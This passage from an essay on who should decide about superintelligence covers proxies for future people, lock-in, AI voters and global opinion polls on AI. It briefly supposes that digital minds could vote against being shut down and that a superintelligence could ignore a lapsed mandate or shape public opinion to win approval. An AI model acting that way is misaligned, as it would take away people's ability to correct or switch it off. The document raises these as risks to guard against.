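Tännsjö sketched the same result in 2007, using a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion others whose lives would be barely worth living. If proxies speak only for the people who will actually exist, they will approve of either choice, because the people they represent will be glad to exist. If every possible person has a proxy with one vote, the eleven billion win. Weighting the votes by stakes reverses this, unless the less happy population is large enough. As a utilitarian, he can accept the outcome, but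 he finds this way of representing future people too far-fetched.

### Which answer can democrats accept?

The influence of future people on decisions about superintelligence depends on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, which philosophers still dispute. If it can, their influence would be enormous. In calculating when to launch, Bostrom counted only living people, many of whom could die waiting. Suppose instead that we count everyone who could ever live, and that humanity would last a million years if it survived, with its welfare spread evenly over that time. A ten-year delay would lose at most 0.001% of that welfare, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would add about 1% in expectation, a thousand times as much. Proxies for all possible people would outvote a woman with cancer who needs a cure this year, and would do so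 again whenever another ten-year delay seemed likely to make the launch slightly safer.

Suppose instead that existing can't be better or worse than never existing. Then contingent people have no stake, and their proxies abstain. The only voters are the living and proxies for future people who will exist whatever we do. Since most future people are contingent, Arrhenius expects that the living would in practice rule the world. That suits anyone who dislikes the Repugnant Conclusion, but it has a terrible consequence. Suppose an option would create 1,000 people in constant agony, each with a welfare of −50, and make each of the eight living people better off by 1. The proxies for those 1,000 people would have to abstain, and the option would pass by 8 to 0. If a miserable life could be worse than never existing, their proxies could vote, and the option would lose by 50,000 to 8.

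Many people would prefer a compromise in which we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. Proxies would then vote only against bad lives. Under this rule, the option that creates people in agony loses, and A beats B in the earlier example. But if one future person in a million would be miserable, her proxy would vote for humanity to have no future, and the proxies for the other 999,999 could not vote the other way. It is also hard to explain why a bad life is worse than nothing if a good life isn't better than nothing.

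None of these can be a neutral rule for an election. Whoever appoints the proxies has to tell them how much existence is worth, and that instruction can decide the result before anyone votes. Arrhenius presents his theorem as ideal theory, not as a design for a parliament.

A proxy could have the more modest task of defending future people's ability to correct our mistakes. Whoever lives in 2200 will probably want that ability, and a proxy can defend it without a theory of existence and without knowing who those people will be, how many there will be, or how they will want to use it.

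### Paternalism towards future people

People alive today might think it kinder to restrict their descendants' choices. Andreas Bengtson examines such cases in his 2020 dissertation *Who Should Decide?* In one, a pregnant woman named Lola commits her future child, Kim, to twelve months of military service at age 19, with no way out. Lola thinks military discipline is part of a good life and fears that Kim would rather travel.

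Bengtson argues that this is paternalism in the ordinary sense. Lola interferes with Kim's freedom without Kim's consent, and only because she believes it will be good for Kim. Bengtson then imagines a country that does the same to everyone born after a certain date by requiring military service. The country already has enough soldiers, but it wants to strengthen its future citizens' characters and doesn't trust them to choose service themselves. Such a policy can treat future people paternalistically even though nobody knows who they will be. It also binds them, so on the all-subjected principle they should have had a say in it. The country would then seem to wrong them in two ways, by deciding for them what is good for them and by leaving them out of the decision.

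He extends the argument to constitutions that take choices away from future voters because the present generation doesn't trust them. Permanently fixing an AI ruler's values could be a much more serious case. Suppose today's voters required the AI to protect religious freedom for ever, because they feared that their great-grandchildren might become fanatics. Religious freedom is a good cause, but the great-grandchildren could never reconsider what it requires, even in a dispute that nobody foresaw in 2026.

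Parents make many decisions for their children without asking them, such as which language to teach them first. This is mostly acceptable because a small child can't yet decide, and because the parents' power ends when the child grows up. Lock-in would leave every later generation in the small child's position, with no prospect of taking over the decisions made for it.

Bengtson concludes that people who will live in 2200 have no claim to a place in our demos, even on climate policy. He rejects both the all-affected and the all-subjected principle, and is drawn to the relational egalitarians' view of democracy as a way of relating as equals. On his account, people are related in the relevant way only if they can adjust to each other's conduct and talk with each other, and we can't do this with people who will live in 2200.

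This may be a good reason not to give them votes, but it doesn't make lock-in acceptable. If equality between people matters because it is bad for some people to rule others without having to answer to them, then ruling people who can never object looks worse than ruling people who can.

### Limits on what the living may decide

We could limit what the living may do to future people instead of giving future people votes. In *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, Ekeli considers two ways to make legislatures pay more attention to the future. One, which Andrew Dobson proposed, gives future people their own representatives. The other gives a minority of ordinary legislators special powers. In the version Bengtson adapts from Ekeli, a third of legislators can delay a law or demand a referendum on it.

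If a third of the members of Congress could delay a bill, they could stop Congress from rushing to let an AI system set interest rates or run the courts. Nobody would have to guess what the people of 2200 want, and the legislators would still answer to living voters. But if the delay ended in a referendum, only living people could vote, and they might approve what the delay was meant to prevent.

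A stricter limit would forbid any grant of authority that later voters couldn't revoke. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation bound the next. An AI's authority could likewise lapse unless voters renewed it every ten years. This would work only if people could still enforce the expiry date. A superintelligence that controlled the electricity grid and the police might ignore a lapsed mandate, so the limit would have to prevent it from gaining such control.

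A permanent ban on lock-in would leave each generation free to use AI however it liked during its own time. It would take away only the power to bind later generations, which no generation has a good claim to. One could object that the ban is itself a form of lock-in, since the people of 2200 might want a permanent AI ruler and we would have stopped them from having one. But a later generation could repeal the ban if it proved to be a mistake, whereas nobody could remove a permanent ruler.

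Human extinction would make every later decision impossible, so a limit of this kind also counts against large risks to human survival. It gives much less guidance on whether to build a system that people can reliably switch off. It also does not settle how long to wait, since later people could still build after a temporary pause and may still be able to stop after an early but safe launch.

### Asking people to speak for the future

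In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested whether proxies for future people change what a group decides. They had 180 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan play a game in twelve chains, each made up of five groups of three. The groups in a chain entered the same room one after another and represented successive generations. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and divide the one it chose.

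The first group in each chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both sums shrank by 900 yen for the next group. If it took the smaller sum, the next group had the same choice as before. In seven of the chains, one member of every group had instructions to negotiate on behalf of later groups. That member received only a share of whatever the group took, with no extra reward for negotiating well.

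Among groups with a speaker, 21 of 35 (60%) chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 7 of 25 (28%) among groups without one. In three of the five chains without a speaker, the first four groups all took the larger sum, so the fifth group had to choose between getting nothing and losing 900 yen.

The speakers also seem to have persuaded others. In their groups, 54% of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable sum, compared with 28% of members in groups without a speaker. Speakers made the most difference in groups that included less generous people. Without a speaker, groups chose the sustainable sum only if a questionnaire had classed all three members as concerned for others. With a speaker, 13 of the 21 groups with only one or two such members chose it.

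However, 10 of the 33 speakers whose final view was clear favoured the larger sum, against the interests of the people they were supposed to speak for. Nobody could dismiss them for it, which is what worried Tännsjö about proxies for future generations.

The numbers are also less reliable than they look. Each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions weren't independent. Treating each chain as one observation leaves only twelve, with an average of 3 sustainable choices out of 5 in the chains with speakers and 1.4 in the others. Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have wanted to please their professors, and that players could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room. Speakers also made up a third of their groups, a far larger share than future generations are likely to get in a parliament.

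Later results vary. Saijo (2025), in *Future design*, reviews a decade of this research, which he helped to start. When researchers repeated the game in Dhaka, about 30% of groups chose the sustainable option, with or without a speaker. The researchers then asked all three members to imagine that they were the next generation and say what they would want the present one to choose. The members then returned to their own role and chose again. If their answers differed, the majority decided. With this change, more than 80% of groups chose the sustainable option.

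In Nepal, 64% of participants made the sustainable choice in the ordinary game, and 85% did when they knew that later generations would see the reasons for their choices. A government could copy this by publishing its reasons for each decision about AI, without changing who votes. Saijo also reports that Demeny voting, in which parents cast extra votes for their children, showed no benefit in laboratory tests.

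The Japanese town of Yahaba used the method for real decisions. In 2015 some residents discussed a plan for 2060 as themselves, while others wore festival coats and imagined they had travelled to 2060 at their present age. The first group mostly raised current worries, such as a shortage of nursing homes. The second group was more inventive, and suggested turning a local mountain into a nature park in honour of a writer it had inspired. In a later exercise on the water supply, residents proposed raising their own water rates, and the town did so.

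So proxies can change decisions, though not reliably, and asking everyone to imagine living later may work better. But the games leave out the hardest parts of the problem. The next group existed whatever the players chose, and everyone knew it wanted more money. A proxy for the people of 2200 would have to guess whether they would prefer an early superintelligence or a later one, and the timing might determine which people were born.

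### Could an AI belong to the demos?

Some of the beings alive in 2200 may be artificial. In Bowman's collection, Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask what an AI would have to be like to deserve a place in the demos. They don't think we can exclude it just because it isn't human, since some democratic associations already have towns or companies as members.

Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that the all-affected principle should cover only beings with conscious experience, for whom life can go well or badly. They argue that something shouldn't get a say merely because a decision affects or binds it. A law about chatbots affects chatbots, and an AI designed to reach certain goals has interests in the thin sense that some things help it reach them. But viruses have interests in that sense too, and nobody thinks they should vote. Angell's stricter version of the principle counts only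 the interest in leading an autonomous life. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg find this too narrow, because it suggests that the interests of children and people with severe intellectual disabilities don't deserve political concern.

The all-subjected principle requires agency instead, and they consider several things this could mean:

- The AI is a person in law. A state can grant this status to almost anything. Rivers in India and New Zealand have had it, and Saudi Arabia made a robot called Sophia a citizen.
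- The AI can also follow the law. This excludes rivers. It is harder than it sounds, because laws conflict and use vague terms, and a study of self-driving cars found that even Dutch traffic rules caused trouble.
- The AI can also recognize an authority as legitimate. It would need moral concepts, and would have to tell a government with a right to rule from a gang that merely has the power to punish it.

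In 2022 they thought it plausible that AI would meet the conditions of legal status and obedience to rules, but were unsure about moral judgement and consciousness. AI has become far more capable since then. This is some evidence about agency, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI feels anything, because a model trained on many essays about legitimacy can write a good one whether or not it has any experiences.

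An AI might therefore have one of the two properties without the other. A machine that could suffer but couldn't form political judgements could, like a baby, have a proxy. A machine that reasoned well about politics but felt nothing would have nothing at stake, since no outcome could be better or worse for it. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg suggest that both principles may require both properties. Giving the affected a say is meant to give them influence, which only an agent can exercise, while giving the subjected a say is meant to protect their freedom, which may matter only to a being that can have experiences.

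Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has experiences, and a mistake in either direction would be serious. We might deny rights to billions of beings that can suffer, or give political power to machines to which nothing matters.

### Voters made to order

Suppose an AI has both properties and gets a vote. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what would happen to "one person, one vote" if people could be copied repeatedly. The post is about "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's term for human minds running as software, but the same problem arises for any AI. A company that owned 160 million copies of an AI citizen could outvote everyone who voted in the 2024 US presidential election.

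Parents also create voters, and so do governments when they naturalize immigrants. But a child takes 18 years to reach voting age, and her parents can't determine how she will vote. A company could train an AI to have the company's preferred political opinions and then copy it in minutes.

A reader who replied to *Ideas wanted* thought that giving every copy a vote would force governments to restrict copying severely, and that the alternative was a large majority of copies without votes. All the copies of a mind could instead share a single vote. This seems fair on the day they are copied, when they agree about everything. After ten years in different jobs, they might disagree as much as siblings do, and one might be miserable while another was content. If there were a million of them, each would have a millionth of a vote. A company could also avoid the rule by training many slightly different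 AIs instead of copying one.

Weighting votes by stakes makes the problem worse. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that some digital minds could have "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". Such minds might turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do, according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, and might also become far more numerous, because people can make them much faster. A company could then choose both how many AIs it made and how much each had at stake. For example, if it designed a mind to enjoy life a thousand times as intensely as a human does, that mind's vote would count a thousand times as much.

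Arrhenius's theorem would even give these minds influence before anyone had made them. Suppose a plan would take 10 units of welfare from each of the 8.2 billion people alive and create 100 billion digital minds with a welfare of 1 each. If proxies vote for the minds, the plan passes by 100 billion to 82 billion. If existing can't be better than never existing, those proxies abstain and the plan fails. But someone could get around this by making the minds first and holding the vote afterwards. The minds would then have as much at stake in their own survival as anyone else, and could vote against being shut down.

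For this reason, the existing demos should decide, before anyone creates new voters, whether to allow it. States already control naturalization. Refusing to make an AI keeps out nobody who already exists, so Abizadeh's objection to border controls, that they coerce foreigners who have no say in them, doesn't apply here. If a community wanted AI members, it could give them a fixed share of the seats, however many AIs there were. Each AI would then probably count for less than each human, which would be hard to defend if they were equals.

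Giving AIs votes could also cause lock-in. If they formed a permanent majority, humans could never vote to reverse the decision, and the company that chose the AIs' opinions would also have chosen the government. That is a strong reason not to make beings who might deserve a vote until we know how to include them fairly. If someone makes them anyway, governments can forbid cruelty to them, as they do for animals, without first deciding how many votes they should have.

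## Would a different electorate decide differently?

If Americans, Indians and Nigerians all wanted the same thing done about superintelligence, it would matter less in practice which of them had a vote. Anyone excluded could still object to not being consulted, but the result would be the one they would have voted for. Pollsters can't survey future generations, but they have asked many living people about AI.

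Most of the survey questions are not quite the ones we need to compare electorates. The surveys from many countries cover general attitudes to AI, such as whether it worries people. The polls about building or banning superintelligence come almost entirely from the United States.

### One question in 25 countries

Data from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, can be used to compare electorates. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and with 5,023 Americans that June. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, most of them rich, and met them face to face in ten others, including India and Nigeria. The Australian and American respondents belonged to panels that pollsters had recruited by random sampling.

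The question was whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table shows the answers and each country's 2024 population. Where a row adds up to less than 100%, most of the remaining respondents gave no answer.

| Country | People (millions) | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
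|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 59 | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| Australia | 27 | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| Brazil | 212 | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Greece | 10 | 47% | 39% | 10% |
| Canada | 41 | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Argentina | 46 | 39% | 41% | 13% |
| Spain | 49 | 39% | 38% | 19% |
| Poland | 37 | 37% | 42% | 15% |
| Mexico | 131 | 35% | 47% | 13% |
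| France | 69 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Netherlands | 18 | 34% | 48% | 16% |
| Hungary | 10 | 33% | 47% | 18% |
| Indonesia | 283 | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Kenya | 56 | 31% | 43% | 17% |
| Sweden | 11 | 31% | 45% | 22% |
| South Africa | 64 | 30% | 42% | 18% |
| Germany | 84 | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 124 | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Turkey | 86 | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| Nigeria | 233 | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| Israel | 10 | 21% | 34% | 29% |
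| India | 1,451 | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 52 | 16% | 61% | 22% |

To get the result for a larger electorate, we multiply each country's population by the percentage who are concerned, add up the products, and divide by the total population. India, for example, contributes 0.19 × 1,451 million, or 276 million concerned people. For the democracies, we leave out India, Turkey and Hungary, which V-Dem's 2025 report classified as electoral autocracies.

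| Electorate | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| The 22 democracies | 747 / 2,025 = 37% | 877 / 2,025 = 43% | 289 / 2,025 = 14% |
| All 25 countries | 1,049 / 3,572 = 29% | 1,478 / 3,572 = 41% | 539 / 3,572 = 15% |

No answer gets more than half in any of the three electorates, but the most common answer changes from concern in the United States to the mixed answer in the two larger electorates. A stricter list of democracies that also left out Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria would raise the concerned share to 40%, still behind the mixed answer at 43%. India, which has 41% of the people in the full set, accounts for nearly all of the fall in the concerned share from 37% to 29%. About a quarter of Indians gave none of the three answers.

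Concerned people outnumber excited people in all three electorates, by five to one in the United States and about two to one in all 25 countries together. So if only those two groups voted, the concerned would win every time. But a real vote would also include the people with mixed feelings. Let c, m and e be the shares who are concerned, mixed and excited. If the mixed group has to pick a side, the excited side wins when the fraction of that group joining it is larger than

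1/2 + (c − e) / 2m.

To win, the excited side would need about two-thirds of the mixed group across all 25 countries, and about three-quarters in the democracies. In the United States the formula gives slightly more than 1, so the excited side would lose even if everyone with mixed feelings joined it. A worldwide electorate could therefore decide differently from an American one, but only if most people with mixed feelings joined the excited side.

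On these figures, American voters are among the most worried in the world, although critics of national decisions usually fear that Americans would impose a dangerous technology on everyone else. Their concern has not eased since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the concerned share at 52% in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Almost all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023. The changes since then are small, given the 1.8-point margin of error for the latest sample of 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). If Americans are imposing AI on the world, their companies and government are doing so more than their voters.

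### Other questions, other answers

Two surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out within a week of each other in September 2026, and their headlines seemed to contradict each other. Pew found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth, and that many were pessimistic about inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup's main finding was that optimism outweighed concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, more people were concerned than excited in 23 of 25 countries, with Israel and South Korea the exceptions.

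Both can be right. Gallup also asked adults who were aware of AI whether it would improve their daily lives, and majorities in 25 countries thought so. A Kenyan shopkeeper may expect AI to help with her accounts and still worry that her son will lose his job to it. She might vote for AI on a ballot about accounts but against it on one about jobs. Whoever words the question can therefore influence the result as much as whoever draws up the list of voters.

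Gallup and Stanford HAI both find that people in the West worry more about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in rich countries with many daily users of AI tend to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in North America and Europe.

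For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 83% expected a wide range of benefits, and 70% thought regulation was necessary (The New Times, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*). Because "regulation" covers everything from a label on AI-generated pictures to a ban on superintelligence, the large majority for it across so many countries is encouraging but limited evidence that electorates agree.

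Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2024 data from 29 countries on attitudes to three specific uses of AI. About six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing an operation. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

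The choice of electorate can decide a vote even when differences between countries explain little of the variation in opinion. Suppose half the world's countries favour a proposal by 61% to 39% and the other half oppose it by the same margin. The variance between countries is then 0.11², or about 0.012, and the total variance of a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly is 0.25. Differences between countries explain only about 5% of the total, yet the two halves would reach opposite decisions.

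### Polls about building superintelligence

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an inventory of AI polls, shows how narrow the evidence on superintelligence is. It lists 78 questions about people's own use of AI, covering 24 countries, but five about a ban on superintelligence. One organization asked all five in one country, and average agreement was 62.8%.

The Future of Life Institute has described the 64% result of its American poll, released with the Statement on Superintelligence, as opposition to developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes the same result as support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. A person could accept the first position and reject the second, since a pause affects systems well short of superintelligence.

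Transformer reported that 73% of respondents in the same poll wanted slow and heavily regulated development, and 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone who chose another answer, or none, as an opponent. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) analysis, majorities thought the benefits were good reasons to develop superhuman AI, and majorities also thought the risks were good reasons not to.

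American polls from 2026 point to caution but not to one policy:

- In June the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. A majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either an outright ban or no rules at all, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).
- In September most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*).
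- Later that month, 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).
- Just before the November elections, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

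These results are consistent with each other if people want AI without superintelligence, or if many people picked whichever option sounded most moderate. To distinguish these explanations, a pollster would have to offer the same people a ban, a pause, a licence and free development in one question, and describe the drawbacks of each.

A Politico poll published in September 2026 comes closest to an international vote on the pace of AI development. It covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, an Azerbaijani news report from Vesti.az, between 45.1% and 50.8% in each country thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks. Between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted more powerful models for their potential benefits.

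Reweighting the six countries can't reverse this result, because the lowest share for slowing down is higher than the highest share for going faster. That is real evidence of agreement, and it includes the 44% of Trump's voters who wanted to slow down even though he opposes robust regulation. But the six countries have only about 8% of the world's people, and all are in the part of the world that worries most about AI. Slowing down is also a much weaker demand than a ban.

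### Missing countries and weak opinions

The 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey contain about 44% of humanity. The largest missing country is China, which is also one of the two countries most able to build a superintelligence. In the surveyed countries, concerned people outnumber excited ones by 510 million (1,049 million to 539 million). To cancel that lead, the excited share of China's 1.41 billion people would have to exceed the concerned share by about 36 percentage points. The largest such gap in any surveyed country is Israel's, at 8 points. But across all 4.6 billion people in the missing countries, a gap of 11 points would be enough. That is not far above Israel's, so we cannot say with confidence from these data whether humanity as a whole is more concerned than excited.

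Some surveys also use samples that don't represent each country's population well. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% of respondents used AI regularly, but Poushter and colleagues found that fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI. The Melbourne and KPMG sample therefore probably overrepresents people who are educated and online, though farmers without a good internet connection also have interests in the decision.

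The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that wants public views to shape AI, covers even more countries. It collects answers from thousands of people in over 70 of them and publishes the data, according to its *Global Dialogues Challenge*. The data are useful for learning what people in very different places care about, but less useful for predicting a vote. If 7,000 people took part, there would be an average of about 100 per country, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The topics also vary between rounds; the eighth was about how to share the wealth that AI creates, according to the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*.

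Many survey answers may not express much of an opinion. In Indonesia, 43% of adults told Pew that they had heard nothing about AI, yet 95% said how its growing use made them feel. So at least 38% described their feelings about something they had heard nothing about. They may have been reacting to the interviewer's words or being polite. Half an hour of discussion or one frightening news story could change such answers, and people would encounter plenty of both in a campaign before a real vote.

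The answer options also affect survey results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five, so the wording changed the size of the lead but not its direction. A middle answer can also hide strong feelings. In Ipsos's (2026) survey of 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52% on average) and also the most likely to be excited about it (56%), so at least 8% of them must be both.

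Survey results on trust in government vary even more. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI in 2025, while Pew's figure for March of that year was 44%. Both could be accurate, since the surveys used different samples and questions.

In a country that punishes dissent, people may also hide what they think. If its leaders promote AI, someone might say she is excited about it because that seems the safe answer. Pollsters can get round this with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and ask only *how many* each person agrees with. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "the government should stop building more powerful AI". If the first group agrees with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 1.6, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has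 revealed her answer. Without such a check, high enthusiasm in an autocracy is hard to interpret. But fear may not explain all of it, because people in free countries such as South Korea are fairly relaxed about AI too.

### Approving a policy and authorizing someone

Suppose a survey of every adult, free of all these problems, showed that 80% of humanity, including a majority in every country, wanted to ban superintelligence until it is safe. No company could then claim public support for building it sooner, and a government that imposed a ban would know that most people wanted it.

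It still would not authorize any particular government to impose the ban. People can approve of a policy without approving of those who would carry it out. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27% trusted China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put these two countries in charge of a worldwide ban. A South African might support every limit in that treaty and still not want the United States and China to enforce it.

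Finding a regulator whom people trust doesn't solve the problem either. The median share who trusted their own country to regulate AI was 55%, and in India it was 89%. But trusting someone to do a job well is different from giving them the right to do it. A patient can admire a surgeon without having agreed to an operation. Someone who answers a poll has no reason to think that anyone will act on her answer, and she can't withdraw it a month later.

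A survey can't replace a vote, though the vote may add no information if the survey has already revealed the result. Even if pollsters could predict an election perfectly, the leading candidate would have no right to take office without the election being held. Until people vote, they can change their minds, persuade one another, or use their numbers to bargain for a better proposal. Whoever commissions a survey also chooses the questions and is free to ignore the answers, as with the consultations that Lazar and Pascal criticize.

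A law could make a survey's result binding. The people in the sample would then decide for everyone, much as a jury does, and their answers would have authority. But that authority would come from the law, and someone would first have to be entitled to pass that law for the whole world.

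## How a first worldwide electorate could be formed

Nobody has the job of calling a worldwide vote on superintelligence. Only the world's voters could properly give someone that job, and they can't act together until somebody organizes them. We can get around this circularity in three ways: derive the list of voters from a principle, start with an unrepresentative body and let it expand its own membership, or set up a body without proper authority and hope that people approve of it later.

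Under the all-affected principle, nearly everyone alive should have a say in a decision to build a superintelligence, and no prior vote is needed to establish this. But Valentini, following Christian List and Koenig-Archibugi, distinguishes a demos in the sense of the people who ought to have a say from a demos in the sense of a group able to run a democracy together. Eight billion people can be a demos in the first sense while still lacking a register of voters, a ballot paper and any reason to accept losing a vote.

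These gaps are no reason to give up, as Valentini argues using the example of the abolition of slavery. When slavery was common, hardly anyone could have shown how a society would manage without it. Still, somebody has to start with something less than ideal.

### A flawed body that widens itself

*Global Democracy: In the Beginning* (Goodin, 2010) compares global democracy with the gradual widening of the British franchise. In 1832 Parliament extended the vote to only about one man in five in England and Wales. It added many more working men in 1867 and 1884, nearly all men and most women over 30 in 1918, and the remaining women over 21 in 1928. A narrower electorate had chosen each parliament that widened the franchise, so the new voters never had to vote on their own admission. Members of Parliament didn't have to solve the boundary problem either, because they only had to agree that too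 few people had the vote, which is easier than agreeing on exactly who should have it.

They also had selfish reasons to widen it. Parties hoped to win the new voters, and in 1832 many politicians feared a revolution. A worldwide body would need similar pressures. Suppose the United States and China set up a council on AI, as Scher and colleagues propose. The council seems more likely to add members if it enforces a ban on development than if it licenses development. To enforce a ban, the two countries would need others to admit inspectors and report hidden data centres, and could offer them seats in return. They would need much less help if the council existed to let them build, so it could keep two members for ever.

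Britain is a less encouraging example on timing. A woman born there in 1832 was 86 before any woman could vote for a member of Parliament. Later parliaments could repeal the many laws that men had made without her, but if a council of two countries approved a superintelligence in its first years, a wider council might be unable to reverse the decision. The founders could guard against this by allowing the early council only to forbid or delay projects. They could also have its powers lapse after ten years unless its member states by then contained, say, half of humanity.

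### Approval after the fact

The US constitution came into force in breach of the existing rules. Under the Articles of Confederation, any change needed the agreement of all thirteen state legislatures. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 declared that the approval of conventions in nine states would be enough. Rhode Island sent no delegates and held out until 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the US Senate had voted to cut off its trade. Most of those who could vote for delegates to the state conventions were white men with property, and about 18% of the population lived in slavery.

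Hardly any Americans now think the constitution is void for these reasons. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore cites such precedents to defend an imperfect start to worldwide decisions about AI. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion of women.

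This is a good argument about rules that people can amend. Americans who approve of their constitution today are approving of a document that their predecessors changed and that they can change again. (Even so, it took a civil war to end slavery, and nobody can ask the people who died enslaved whether they approve.)

Later approval would do much less to justify a superintelligence that nobody could switch off. People who can't refuse may say yes because they see no point in saying no. And if the system had killed everyone, nobody would be left to object, so only generations that survived the gamble could vote on it.

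People might also approve of a superintelligence because it shaped their opinions. If a surgeon operated on a woman's brain without asking her, and the operation made her grateful to surgeons, her gratitude would not be evidence that he was right to operate. A superintelligence with lasting authority could similarly shape the opinions of a whole population, because it could run the schools and choose the news.

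People's approval of a founding can be much weaker evidence that it was good if the new institution has shaped their views. Suppose a founding is equally likely to have been good or bad. If people approve of good foundings 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, their approval raises the chance that this one was good from 50% to 80%. But if the institution shapes them so thoroughly that they approve of good foundings 95% of the time and bad ones 90% of the time, their approval raises it only to 51%.

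Founders who count on people's later approval have to leave them able to withhold it, and nobody can promise that an AI system they don't know how to control will leave people that ability.

### Four rules for counting votes

Whoever founds a worldwide body must also choose how it decides. Consider four rules:

- One person, one vote.
- One state, one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, which decides important questions by a two-thirds majority and others by a simple one.
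- A double majority, which requires a majority of states that also contain at least half of the world's people.
- One person, one vote, with a separate veto for the people most exposed to the decision.

We can compare them by the smallest share of humanity that could carry or block a decision. The United Nations estimates that the world had 8.09 billion people in mid-2023. A simple majority of the UN's 193 member states is 97. The 97 smallest, from Tuvalu up to Israel, have 278 million people in total. If each held a referendum and the yes side barely won in all of them, about 139 million people, or 1.7% of humanity, would have carried the decision.

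The table shows the result of the same method for each rule, assuming everyone could vote and did. Nobody has a list of the people most exposed to superintelligence, so in the last row the veto is held by a group the size of Peru's population, 33.8 million people.

| Rule | Smallest share that could carry a decision | Smallest share that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | Just over 50% | 50% |
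| One state, one vote (simple majority) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| One state, one vote (two-thirds majority) | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| Double majority | 25% | 1.7% |
| One person, one vote, with a veto for the most exposed | Just over 50% | 0.2% |

These figures are theoretical limits, since Tuvalu, Libya and Israel are unlikely to form a bloc, but they show how badly one state, one vote can misrepresent people. The 96 largest states have about 96% of the world's population and could still be outvoted. According to the UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, representation is distorted further because governments appoint the delegates and opposition parties have no voice.

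One person, one vote could instead let a few populous countries outvote all the others. India and China have 35% of the world's people, and adding the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil brings the share to just under 52%. If everyone in these seven countries voted the same way, they could overrule the other 186. That is very unlikely, because surveys find that people disagree about AI far more within countries than between them.

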